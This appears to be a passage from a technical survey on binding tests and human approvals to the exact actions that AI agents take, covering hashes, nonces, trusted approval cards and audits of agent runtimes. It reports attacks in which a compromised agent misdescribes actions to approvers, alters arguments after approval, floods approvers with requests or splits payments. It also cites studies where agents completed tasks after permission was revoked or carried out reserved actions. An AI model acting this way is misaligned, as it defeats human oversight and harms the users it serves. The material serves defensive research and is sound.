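# Binding verification evidence to the specific action it is meant to authorize

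## What it means for a check to cover an action

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files or send payments through a surrounding program, called the harness. Before an agent makes a lasting change, called an effect, the people responsible usually want a reason to allow it. They may rely on a test run, a colleague's approval, a safety evaluation, or an attestation, which is a signed statement about a named thing, such as how a program was built. Any record used this way is evidence. Binding is a checkable link between a piece of evidence and the exact action it covers. Without it, good evidence can end up supporting an action that nobody examined.

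Research on this problem is fragmented. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers on the layer where coding agents run their commands into 17 categories. Some papers in different categories described the same problem, that a check can go out of date before anyone acts on it, but they had no shared term for it.

Suppose an agent runs a test suite on commit A, a saved version of a program's code, and every test passes. A person then approves deploying A to staging, a test copy of the system that customers don't use. Later, the agent deploys a different version, commit B, to production, the live system, and cites the test run and the approval as its reasons. Both are genuine, but neither covers this deployment, because the tests ran on different code and the approval was only for staging.

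### Four faults of fit, and one of quality

The story as it stands is a case of mismatch because the evidence is about something other than what the agent deployed. The delay doesn't matter, since the evidence would have fitted just as badly if the agent had deployed B one second after the approval. Shipped products have had this fault too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gathers seventeen advisories, which are public notices of repaired security flaws, from three agent products, and mismatch accounts for twelve of them.

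If the agent keeps to commit A and to staging, but a colleague upgrades the staging database during the hour, the test result goes stale because nobody has tested A against the new database. The result was true when the test ran, but a fact it depended on has since changed. An approval goes stale in the same way when the approver withdraws it. Santos-Grueiro describes a deployment whose only approval is gone while the program, target and specification are unchanged. A check that compares versions still passes, so the deployment goes through. Programmers have long called this gap time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU.

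Replay means reusing evidence on an occasion it wasn't issued for. For example, the agent deploys commit A to staging as agreed, a colleague clears the environment for another trial, and the agent deploys A there again on the old approval. The commit and target match the approval, and the conditions may too, but the approval covered only the first deployment. The harm is clearer with payments, where reusing the approval for one invoice results in two transfers.

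Evidence can also become detached from the details of the check that produced it. Suppose the deployment step receives only the line "tests passed, deployment approved", with no record of the commit, environment or test configuration. The result may still apply, since A may be the commit going to staging, but nobody can confirm that from the evidence, so a mismatch or a stale result goes unnoticed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of tests that passed on a revision of the code three merges old. Unless the system records which revision the agent worked from, that failure can't show up in its logs.

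Binding a check to an action doesn't help if the check was weak or wrong. Suppose the tests ran on B, the person gave a one-time approval to put B into production, and nothing changed in between. B may still lose customers' orders if no test places one. Jarmak's rule is that a pass establishes only what that test can detect. The result may also be unreliable. Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects, in which developers reran 3.2% of builds on an unchanged commit, and 67.73% of the rerun builds changed their outcome. Developers rerun the builds they already distrust, so the figure is weak evidence about builds in general. But the conflicting results were for the same commit, so binding them to it more tightly would not have made them more accurate.

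### Hashes, signatures, nonces and the enforcement point

Software can detect mismatches between a check and an action with a few standard tools. One is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. NIST, the US standards agency, expects that nobody can feasibly find two inputs to an approved hash function that give the same digest, or an input that gives a digest chosen in advance. According to NIST, changing a single bit of the data yields a completely different digest. Software can therefore check whether the code being released is the code that passed the tests by comparing two digests. The comparison covers only the hashed data, so a digest of A's code doesn't show where the code is going.

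A digital signature shows who vouched for the data. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The signature covers the digest instead of the full message, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains, so any change to the message makes the signature invalid. A valid signature does not make a statement true, and it may not even show that the signer knew what the statement was. In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (1994), Abadi and Needham warned against inferring that someone who signs already encrypted material knows its content. A signature also does not expire, so an approval of A will still verify next month.

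A nonce, a value used only once, ties an approval to one occasion. *Attacking Authentication Protocols* explains that if you send someone a number you have never used for that purpose before, any reply that depends on knowing that number is newer than your message. In the example, the deployment service would give each request a fresh number, the approver would sign the number along with the commit and the target, and the service would mark the number as used after deploying. A second deployment on the same approval would then fail, for as long as the service keeps its list of used numbers.

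These comparisons belong at the enforcement point, the component that carries out the effect, because it is the last place where the action can be refused. NIST distinguishes it from the decision point, which makes the access decision that the enforcement point applies. In the example, the enforcement point is the service that holds the production credentials. A rule in the agent's instructions or a dialog in a chat window comes earlier, which leaves a gap between the check and the effect. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, quoted on the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, include complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. If the agent can also reach production through an ordinary command line, it can bypass the service's checks.

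### Evidence as a record

It helps to picture a piece of evidence as a form with seven entries. For the example, the test run and the approval might look like this:

| Entry | Test run | Approval | Fault if the entry does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | every test passed | deployment may go ahead | weak or wrong check |
| Object | digest of commit A | digest of commit A | mismatch |
| Conditions | test configuration, library and database versions | staging database unchanged, approval still standing | stale |
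| Issuer | test service | the approver, by signature | mismatch, if the issuer has no say over this object |
| Time of issue | 10:00 | 10:05 | stale, if a condition changed afterwards |
| Action | any step that requires this test suite | one deployment to staging, nonce 7141 | mismatch, if the target differs; replay, if the nonce is spent |
| Expiry | when a condition changes | 12:00 | stale |

An empty entry means the evidence is detached. The two action entries differ because a test result can properly support many deployments of the same commit, whereas this approval covered only one deployment.

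Evidence covers an action if every entry in it fits the action at the moment the action takes effect. At 11:05 the deployment service computes the digest of B, which differs from the digest in both records. The target also differs from the one in the approval. The service should refuse even though the approval has not expired and its nonce is unused, because a single mismatch is enough. It should also refuse if its only evidence is "tests passed, deployment approved", because that gives it nothing to compare with the action. Abadi and Needham gave the general rules that the interpretation of a message should depend only on its content, and that designers should set out the conditions for acting on it where a reviewer can judge them.

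Formats differ in what they record. The acceptance record that Jarmak recommends for code holds the version of the program under test, the repository revision beneath it, the version and configuration of the test software, the environment, the times and the raw result. Its status can be accepted, rejected or indeterminate. A test is indeterminate if it cannot be shown to have run on the intended program, and it should then be run again. A pass for one version never carries over to another, however small the difference. The execution contract in *Proof of Execution* (2026) records more about permission, including who acts, with which capabilities, under which version of the policy, within which time window, and where to look up a revocation. Santos-Grueiro separates the grant, a recorded permission, from its premises, the outside facts on which it depends, because different owners often control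 the two.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may access the object named in it. The definition does not include the occasion or conditions of that access.

Evidence that doesn't fit an action can be hard to spot from its content alone. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested this on computer-network tasks by taking one successful run from each of three tasks and swapping in evidence from the wrong router, a substituted record, or a reading from before a network fault. A baseline that judged only whether the content satisfied the task accepted all 27 cases. A fixed rule that checked origin and freshness rejected all 27, and adding a verifier agent changed no decisions. The 27 cases are repeats of only three runs,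 so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. The reason for the result is general, though, because the content of such evidence is in order and the problem is in its origin or freshness.

### Why agents sharpen an old problem

People also act on old approvals, but agents do it over long stretches of work, after many steps that no one watches. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that common delegation tokens establish at the time of issue whether a client may act for a user, but an agent keeps using that authority throughout a session in which the safety of each step depends on what has already happened.

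Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks, with instructions that permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. When the agent received no signal of this, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 and Gemma 4 in 34. A factual notice of the change reduced these counts to 1, 0 and 10. The agent had no way to detect some of the silent changes, so any completion after those was bound to be unauthorized. But it could have detected 14 of them by reading the facts again, and GPT still completed the task after 8 of these and Sonnet after 9. In a coding version of the study, GPT, Sonnet and Claude Fable 5 published to production in all 12 runs where the owner had silently revoked permission and the release service checked only the state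 of the code, and every published version passed its tests.

What a tool returns, such as a file's content or the status of an approval, stays in the agent's context, which is the text the model receives before each step. Ordinarily, nothing updates that text when the source changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a stale observation as one that is still in the context although reading the same source now would give a different result. In the paper's example, an agent reads that free shipping starts at 100, someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent then reports that an order of 60 does not qualify.

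The experimenters built 40 question-answering tasks on this pattern. In each, the agent read a document containing a false fact, and they restored the true text immediately afterwards. When nothing refreshed the context, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 tasks correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three scored 40 without the switch. An alert that the file had changed raised the counts only to 26, 23 and 31. Software that updated or removed the outdated text brought every model to 40. The switch came after every decisive reading, which is about the worst possible timing, so these are not everyday failure rates.

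A model does not always use a new fact that is in its context. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that even frontier reasoning models can answer with an old value when the context also contains the current one. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios about outdated memories, found that a model may recognize a memory as outdated and still not apply the updated fact. Both results favor an enforcement point that looks up the current facts itself.

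Agents also pass work to other agents, and the conditions tend to get lost when they do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that summarizes the user's task and gives part of the summary to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running program but not the user. The tool can authenticate the call, but nothing connects the call to what the user allowed.

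Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured this loss on 600 ordinary office tasks with no attacker. Each task mixed work to be done with actions that the user had reserved, such as preparing a batch of vendor payments without issuing any. A single agent carried out a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks, compared with 2.7% for hierarchies with one level of supervisors and 19.8% for those with three. At every depth, more than 70% of the lost restrictions were lost at the first handoff, so deeper hierarchies mostly added chances for an earlier loss to lead to a reserved action. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and different exposure to tools, so depth alone may not explain the rise.

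Xu and colleagues found that the effect of a check depended on where the user's permission was recorded. When a separate component compared every pending call with the user's original request, unauthorized actions fell in all six model configurations, and task completion fell by 1.6 points. When the agents instead passed permissions down with the work, unauthorized actions stopped altogether, but the system also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required, because the delegating agents could not foresee what later work would need and cut the permissions too far. Even the original request can go out of date during a long task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends that agents be interrupted if permission is revoked mid-task, since a check at the start would miss the change.

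## Describing the action exactly and showing it to the approver

An enforcement point can compare an approval with an action only if both are written in the same form. An agent's tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, does not yet provide that form, because calls with different text can do the same thing and the same call can do different things depending on the folder it runs in.

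The usual fix has five steps. Software outside the agent's reach turns the tool call into a canonical description, which writes the action in one fixed way, and computes its digest. It then shows the approver the action from that description, not from the agent's own account. The approver signs the digest. Finally, the service executes the description it stored, even if the agent later sends something different.

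In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) that follows these steps, and compared it with versions that each leave something out. They don't claim the idea as their own. Microsoft had already specified a similar approval in ADR 0030, a design record for its Agent Governance Toolkit.

### From a tool call to a digest

Suppose Dana's agent is about to email the May report to Lee by running a mail program. The canonical description might look like this, with line breaks added for reading:

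```
{"args":["mailer","--attach","/srv/reports/may.pdf","--to","lee@example.com"],
"cwd":"/srv/reports",
"env":{"PATH":"/usr/bin"},
"principal":"dana",
"recipients":["lee@example.com"],
"session":"s-204",
"tool":"run_command"}
```

"cwd" is the working directory, the folder where the program starts. PATH lists the folders that the computer searches for a program called "mailer". The principal is the person the agent acts for. Lee's address appears twice because the software copies every recipient into one list so that the display can't omit any.

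| Field | Dana approved | The agent later presents | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | run_command | run_as_admin | the program gets wider powers |
| Arguments | may.pdf | payroll.pdf | a different file goes out |
| Recipient | lee@example.com | lee@example.org | a stranger may receive it |
| Working directory | /srv/reports | /srv/inbox | the program may load other settings |
| Environment | PATH=/usr/bin | PATH=/srv/tools | "mailer" may be another program |
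| Principal | dana | omar | the email goes out on Omar's authority |
| Session | s-204 | s-205 | the approval came from another conversation |

Any of these changes gives a different digest, so the service refuses without having to work out which field changed or whether the change was harmful. The choice of fields therefore decides what the approval covers.

The software also has to write each value in one standard form. Kodathala and colleagues make file paths absolute, put email addresses in lower case and split shell commands into lists of arguments. When the gateway runs the tool itself, it also follows symbolic links (file names that point to other files). Every tool has a list of permitted arguments, and the gateway denies calls with any others. A call may contain only one amount and one currency, and the gateway never adds amounts together, so a card can't show a small net figure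 when a larger sum is transferred.

Small differences in formatting can break the comparison. ASU and ADR 0030 both use a published standard that allows exactly one way to write JSON, the text format of the example. Microsoft's implementation departs from the standard for decimal numbers, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would give a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. The checker would then refuse the action needlessly, which is the safer way to fail.

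A worse fault arises when one part of a product computes digests and another doesn't. A design record for TYPO3, a web content management system, describes two screens where a person could approve an agent's pending calls. Only one checked a digest, so a person using the other could approve calls that it had never displayed. The developers moved the computation into a single component that both the display and the check now use.

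A description may need to cover facts that are too long to write out or that are not part of the call. Lecture slides from UT Austin show both cases in a description of publishing a makeup quiz. The description names the course, the student, and the opening and closing times, and it gives the questions as a digest. It also lists the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. A teacher who approves this description approves one set of questions for one student, which "publish the quiz" would not convey.

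Even a complete record of a call may not determine its result. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* points out that the same approved call can have a different effect if an alias now refers to something else, a database query returns new rows, or the tool fills in a default value. If Dana approves an email to a mailing list and someone joins the list before it goes out, the call is unchanged but the email reaches one more person. The paper's software, EffectGuard, dry-runs risky actions so that the user can approve the resolved effect. For the mailing list, the description Dana approves would include the individual addresses.

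After the approval, ASU relies little on the agent, which holds only an identifier for the pending approval. When the agent presents that identifier, the gateway runs the stored description. If the agent sends its arguments again and their digest differs, nothing runs. On a laptop, handling a call that needed approval took 3.5 milliseconds at the median and checking the signature took 3.4, excluding network delays and the time a person spends reading.

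### Dynamic linking in payments

Banks had to solve a narrower version of this problem before agents existed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the integrity of the information shown to the payer from the time the code is generated until it is used. The Commission's stated reason was the higher risk of fraud in remote payments.

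The rule for batches shows how much depends on which fields the code is tied to. If a customer approves several payments at once, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. The wording doesn't require it to be specific to how the total is divided among them, although a provider can bind that too.

Amount and payee describe most of what matters in a payment, but an agent's email can do harm through its subject, text or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested a version of ASU that bound every argument but displayed only payee and amount. With a simulated approver, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full display. Both versions bound the same arguments, so the difference came entirely from what the approver could see.

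### Signing what is on the screen

Designers of digital signatures call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign". A cryptocurrency hardware wallet meets it with its own small screen, which receives the transaction directly from a protected chip, so malicious software on the owner's computer can't alter what the screen shows.

In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) applies the requirement to agents and finds two differences from wallets. The agent itself usually writes the summary for the approver, and an attacker may control the agent. Also, a wallet's transaction is easy to describe, while an agent's action may be an obscure command that the software must first decode.

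Weng calls the resulting property Consent Integrity and gives it four conditions. Trusted software must generate the rendering from the action itself. The rendering must include the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations, access to passwords and irreversible deletion. The approver must see and answer it over a channel that the agent can't display anything on or otherwise use. No other action may execute under that consent. Because no software can decode every command, Weng weakens the second condition for real systems. If the software can't classify an action, it must flag this to the approver and not present the action as safe.

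ASU collects its signature with a passkey, a secret key on the user's phone normally used to log in to websites. At login, the website sends the phone a value called a challenge, and the phone signs it together with the site's address. ASU computes the challenge from the action's digest, a nonce and an identifier for the approval, so an ordinary passkey signature also covers the action.

The phone doesn't display the challenge, though. It doesn't need to for a login, where the challenge is just a value to sign, but here it means the user sees only what the web page shows. A dishonest page could display one action and obtain a signature for another. The signature would still prove which digest the phone signed, but not that the user had seen the matching action. ASU sends the page directly from the gateway to the phone, which keeps the agent out of this exchange, but the user still has to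 trust the gateway's page.

Two different actions must never look the same on the card, the panel that the approver reads. Kodathala and colleagues found that they can look the same in the form prompts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, because the software passes on whatever text the tool's server wrote. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted. The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the signed mandate identified the payee by number while the sample card showed a name chosen by the merchant, so two payees could look alike.

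ASU's card names every recipient in its title and marks the type of each value. It makes invisible characters visible and separates names chosen by the agent from the card's own labels. It puts the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted.

### Facts that products left out

The seventeen repaired flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected are a record of which fields developers forgot. Besides the twelve mismatches, they include five approvals that fitted at first but survived a change that should have ended them. Grouped by the missing fact, they look like this:

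| Missing fact | Never covered | Survived a change | What the repaired product checks or shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and its arguments | 6 | 2 | the full command, or the program that its name leads to |
| Folder or machine | 4 | 1 | the working directory, trusted folder or machine |
| Version of the code | 1 | 1 | the commit, or the content of the script |
| Environment | 1 | 0 | a digest of the environment, with the command and folder |
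| Policy in force | 0 | 1 | the policy when the queued action is delivered |

Almost half of the flaws involve programs and arguments. Some approvals for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machines, recorded the outer command but not the command inside it, or the program but not its arguments. Two flaws were in the display, where an installation dialog in the code editor Cursor and an approval text in OpenClaw each hid some of the arguments. A digest of the whole command would not have fixed either flaw, because the approver would have signed it without seeing everything it covered.

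It was also easy to forget to tie an approval to a particular machine and version of the code. OpenClaw could carry out an approved file transfer on a different machine. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user could approve a plugin at one exact commit and get the newest code from a branch with the same name as that commit. The repaired version compares the fetched commit with the one the user approved.

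The five approvals that remained in effect after a change involved a rewritten script, a redirected symbolic link, a changed search path, an edited server entry and a policy that became stricter while an action waited in a queue. Vendors classified four of these five as TOCTOU flaws and none of the other twelve, so a developer who looks only for races between check and use would miss most of the flaws on this list. Three of the repairs check facts outside the request, such as the content of a script, and a canonical description includes those facts only if someone decides to add them.

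These counts don't measure how common such flaws are. Thirteen of the seventeen concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor and two concern Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a repaired version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect outside the scope of that approval or policy. The rules excluded forged approvals, command-parsing errors, and actions that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro also dropped four cases open to more than one reading. A language model applying the same rules to all 21 candidates reached the same decision on 18.

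### How frameworks match an approval to a call

Agents now commonly ask a person before acting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists 15 production systems that do this, though they differ in what they ask about. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve a whole plan and later the finished code change, while OpenAI's Codex asks when an operation would leave its sandbox, the closed-off area where it works. The software then has to match the person's answer to a pending call.

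The simplest way to match a reviewer's decisions to the pending calls is by position. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the current documentation for the JavaScript version of this widely used agent framework, describes a default mode that presents all the pending calls of one turn together and requires the decisions in the same order. If an application mixes up the order, a decision meant for one call applies to another.

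LangChain also has a mode in which each call raises its own request and the reviewer's answer carries that request's identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. It removes the ordering problem, but an identifier alone doesn't tie the approval to the call's arguments. The documentation also warns about using a rule to decide which calls need review. The rule runs again when the agent resumes, and if it no longer requires review, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call.

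OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how approval works in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The SDK saves the state of the run, the application approves or rejects each pending item, and the same run then continues from that state. Santos-Grueiro found that version 0.23.1 looks up each decision by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, so changed arguments need a new decision.

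| Design | What ties the decision to the action | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands SDK | one confirmation for all pending actions | any difference between the actions |
| LangChain, default mode | position in a list | order, arguments, outside facts |
| LangChain, per-call mode | identifier of the request | arguments, outside facts |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | call identifier and argument fingerprint | outside facts |
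| Microsoft's ADR 0030 | digest of the whole action | display, which the host application supplies |
| Weng's prototype | digest of the canonical action | trusted channel to the approver, which it assumes |
| ASU | passkey signature over the digest | honesty of the gateway's page |

ADR 0030 was the strongest outside design that Kodathala and colleagues tested. Its digest covers the whole action, so the service refuses if the action changes after approval or if an extra recipient appears under an unexpected field name. The design does not allow a language model's opinion to replace human approval. However, it does not include a signature by the approver, and it leaves the surrounding application to limit the number of requests. The testers opened 50 pending requests without reaching a limit.

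Santos-Grueiro found that the documentation for Codex doesn't state what a one-time approval binds. Claude Code's documentation describes a second check of where a file path leads, made when the product opens the file. That check covers only the path's destination, and only for actions that open files.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties an approval needs to count as a second factor, meaning a safeguard that still holds when an attacker controls the agent. They audited ten runtimes, the software packages that run agents. They tested nine with a stand-in for the model and judged the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. Some runtimes offer more than one way to ask for approval, so the counts below are of approval mechanisms, not runtimes.

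| Property | What it requires | Audit result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | the agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse the approval | not measured, since approval code inside the agent's own process fails by definition |
| Effect binding | only the action whose digest the user signed can run | 3 of 8 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| Freshness and single use | an approval expires and causes at most one execution | 2 passed, and 5 ran the action twice after a return to an earlier saved state |
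| Trusted rendering | trusted code builds the card, and different actions look different | mostly left to the developer using the package |
| Non-repudiation | an outsider can verify the approval with a public key | none, judging from the documented interfaces |
| Scope integrity | a standing permission stays within the limits the user signed | not audited |
| Flood resistance | the agent can't win approval by asking again and again | none of 7 limited requests within a run |

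All four binding failures occur because the software runs whatever arguments are present when the agent resumes. LangGraph and Agno take them from the saved conversation, so anyone with access to it can change the action and then send a bare approval. Pydantic AI takes them from a message history that the caller supplies. In CrewAI, later code can alter arguments that earlier code approved, which the auditors considered minor. Executing a stored copy of the approved call would fix all four. The auditors found the fault in Agno's latest release, 3.1.3, although the published warning covered only versions up to 3.0.9.

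The results apply to each package as documented, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. The audit didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The lack of a record that outsiders can check may be temporary. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a portable receipt with a signature over the exact action. Outsiders could verify the receipt without relying on the company that ran the agent.

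### What the proof assumes

To check ASU's design, Kodathala and colleagues modeled it in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. In the model, the agent chooses every call and every word of explanation, sees everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin proved that, for any number of sessions, an action can run only if the user approved that action beforehand, and only once for each approval.

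The first of these results assumes that the user decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the phone's owner can register the first passkey, and that the page shows the action that matches the challenge. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, the agent can describe a payment of 500 to an attacker as "send 5 to alice", and the user believes it and signs. The cryptography still works correctly in this attack, because the signature is valid and covers the true action.

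The researchers also used Tamarin to analyze weaker designs. When the agent writes the card, the phone still signs the right digest, but the proof that the user approved the action fails. When the approval covers only a run or a session, the binding fails too, even though each approval still works only once. All 53 statements they checked matched their predictions. The proof can't establish that people read the card, so the researchers turned to experiments for evidence about the approver.

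### Tests with simulated and model approvers

Kodathala and colleagues ran these experiments with language models and rule-based simulated approvers, not people. One simulated approver compares the whole card with the action the task calls for, which is more than any person would manage. Another looks at the main fields and misses differences at assumed rates, such as 20% for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign.

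Binding worked as the theory predicts against four kinds of attack that begin after the user has approved: changing the arguments, reusing the approval, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a symbolic link. These attacks succeeded every time when the approval covered only the run or session, and never succeeded against ASU. The gateway refuses these actions by design, so the result is more a check that the software works than a discovery.

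The more informative test used an agent that lies before the approval. The researchers took 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its user's task. The compromised agent requested the attacker's action but described the one the user expected. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time with ASU's card. The attacks that succeeded with ASU's card were all actions that the gateway's policy allowed without approval.

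The 3% applies to the approver that compares everything. For an approver that believes the agent's words whenever they are on the screen, ASU was no better than the agent's own card, at 54%, because it still showed the agent's explanation in a box. Removing the box lowered the figure to 5%. This suggests that a deployment should leave the explanation out unless its approvers are known to ignore it.

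Language models didn't make that mistake. The researchers gave 15 current models, acting as automated approvers, 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card, and every model improved. In one case, the user had asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to another address without mentioning it. All 15 models approved this when they saw the description but refused it when they saw the card. Removing the agent's explanation from the card barely changed the models' decisions.

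The jump from 30% to 98% reflects better information more than better judgment. In several groups of attacks, the description gave no sign of anything wrong, so no approver could have caught those attacks by reading it. The models did worst, at 88%, on attacks that were visible on the card but replaced one plausible value with another.

The fuller card also led models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, while they had refused none from the description. Most of these refusals came from the test materials. The researchers had used placeholders for the message texts, and the models cited the placeholder as the reason in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. Real messages would avoid this problem, but a fuller card will always give an approver more to object to.

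Using a separate phone brought no measurable gain. A trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no second device and no signature, did as well as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons on the scripted attacks and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions came from standing permissions, which the simpler version didn't offer. But none of the attacks took over the computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help. The European Commission accepts a single device for payments if the provider adds safeguards, such as separate secure environments on the device. The phone's signature also gives outsiders something to verify, a benefit that attack success rates don't measure.

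### Asking too often, and not asking at all

An exact card doesn't help if the approver has stopped reading. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that sends up to 30 different harmful requests in one session to get one approved. With no limits on requests, it always succeeded. ASU's standard policy allows one pending card per session and six calls per minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. Under the limits they tested, the agent still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Every card was accurate, but each one gave the approver another chance to make a mistake. The percentages depend on the assumed rate of mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often real people would give in.

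Asking the approver less often helps only if the system still asks about the actions that need review. Weng's prototype keeps a list of trusted tools whose ordinary uses pass without a question. On 1,330 commands from a public catalog of ways to abuse common programs, it let 10.0% through without asking, all through trusted tools. On 28,798 examples of everyday commands, it reported that it couldn't inspect 87.0%, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce the questions but let more abuse through. Weng considers this trade-off unavoidable for software that examines each command only when it is about to run.

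Other harmful actions never reach an approver because each one is too small to need approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent always succeeded in moving $500 in payments of $50 until the researchers limited the running total, after which it always failed. The European Commission anticipated this in its exemption for small remote payments. A provider may skip strong authentication for amounts up to €30, but only while the total since the last authentication is at most €100 or the number of such payments is at most five.

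Running totals work for money, but other harmful combinations of actions can't be added up. Suppose a user lets an agent read customer records and send email, but forbids it to send customer data outside the company. A card for one email can be accurate in every field without showing that the attached table came from those records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time can't detect this, and that a full log reveals it only to reviewers willing to piece the steps together. Its proposed ledger tracks where data came from and shows the approver any forbidden workflow the pending action would complete.

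## Preventing an old approval from being used again

An approval can describe an action exactly and still not limit how often the action happens. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) gives the example of Ann, who requests a transfer of funds and signs the request with a key only she knows. Someone who copies the signed request can have the transfer repeated without being able to forge her signature, because the copy includes a valid one.

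### An old key that looked new

Security researchers learned the need to prevent reuse from a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. In it, Ann and Bob each share a separate permanent key with a server, which issues them a temporary key, called a session key, for one conversation.

| Step | From and to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to server | both names and Ann's nonce |
| 2 | server to Ann | her nonce, Bob's name, the session key K and a packet for Bob, all under Ann's permanent key |
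| 3 | Ann to Bob | the packet, which holds K and Ann's name under Bob's permanent key |
| 4 | Bob to Ann | Bob's nonce, under K |
| 5 | Ann to Bob | Bob's nonce plus one, under K |

Ann gets her nonce back in step 2, so she knows the server answered her present request. Bob gets no such sign in step 3. Steps 4 and 5 show him that the other side holds K now, but not when the server issued it. Denning and Sacco noticed that if a session key leaks, anyone with the key and a recording of step 3 can send the recording to Bob, who will take the old key for a new one and the sender for Ann.

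The packet lacked its time of issue. In *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (1981), Denning and Sacco had the server add the time in step 2, both for Ann and inside Bob's packet, so that Bob can refuse a key that is too old. The Security Protocols Open Repository's entry *Denning-Sacco shared key* shows that the repaired protocol needs only three messages, because the timestamp also replaces steps 4 and 5. Other repairs avoid clocks. Bob can send the server his own nonce to include in the packet, and *A key distribution protocol using event markers* fixes the flaw without requiring anyone to keep absolute time.

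Abadi and Needham stated as a general rule that a key used recently may still be old. Likewise, an approval may be old even if someone sent it a moment ago.

### Four ways to show freshness

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | clocks that nearly agree | a trusted source of time for every machine | a copy works until the time limit, and a wrong clock moves the limit |
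| Nonce | a fresh number from the service before the approver signs | an extra message, and a list of used numbers | a lost message means starting again, and a lost list lets old approvals back in |
| Counter | a number that rises with each approval | stored state on both sides | a lost message leaves a gap, and a restored backup makes old numbers look new |
| Epoch number | a current number that the owner raises to end all earlier approvals | a lookup at every use | a second use in the same epoch passes, and raising the number also ends approvals that people still want |

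Timestamps became popular because they require fewer messages. *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* (Neuman and Stubblebine, 1993) reports that most production authentication services had adopted them by then, including Kerberos, a widely used login system. But Abadi and Needham warned that the difference between clocks must be much smaller than the time a message stays valid. If an approval lasts five minutes and the service's clock is four minutes slow, the service will accept it for nine. A fast clock on the approver's computer is also dangerous. If it is an hour ahead, an approval signed at 10:05 is stamped 11:05, and a copy kept until then still looks new.

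A nonce doesn't depend on clocks, but a predictable one needs protection. In Abadi and Needham's example, a computer asks a server for the time and includes a nonce in its request so that it can recognize the reply. If an attacker can guess the nonce, they can obtain a reply for it in advance, and the computer may later accept that old time as current. Encrypting the nonce in the request prevents this.

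Timestamps and epoch numbers show only that an approval is recent enough. If the agent uses the same approval twice within a minute, both uses pass. To reject the second use, the service has to keep a record, such as a list of the nonces it has already accepted. An expiry time keeps that list short, since the service can delete a nonce once its approval has expired.

### One approval, one deployment

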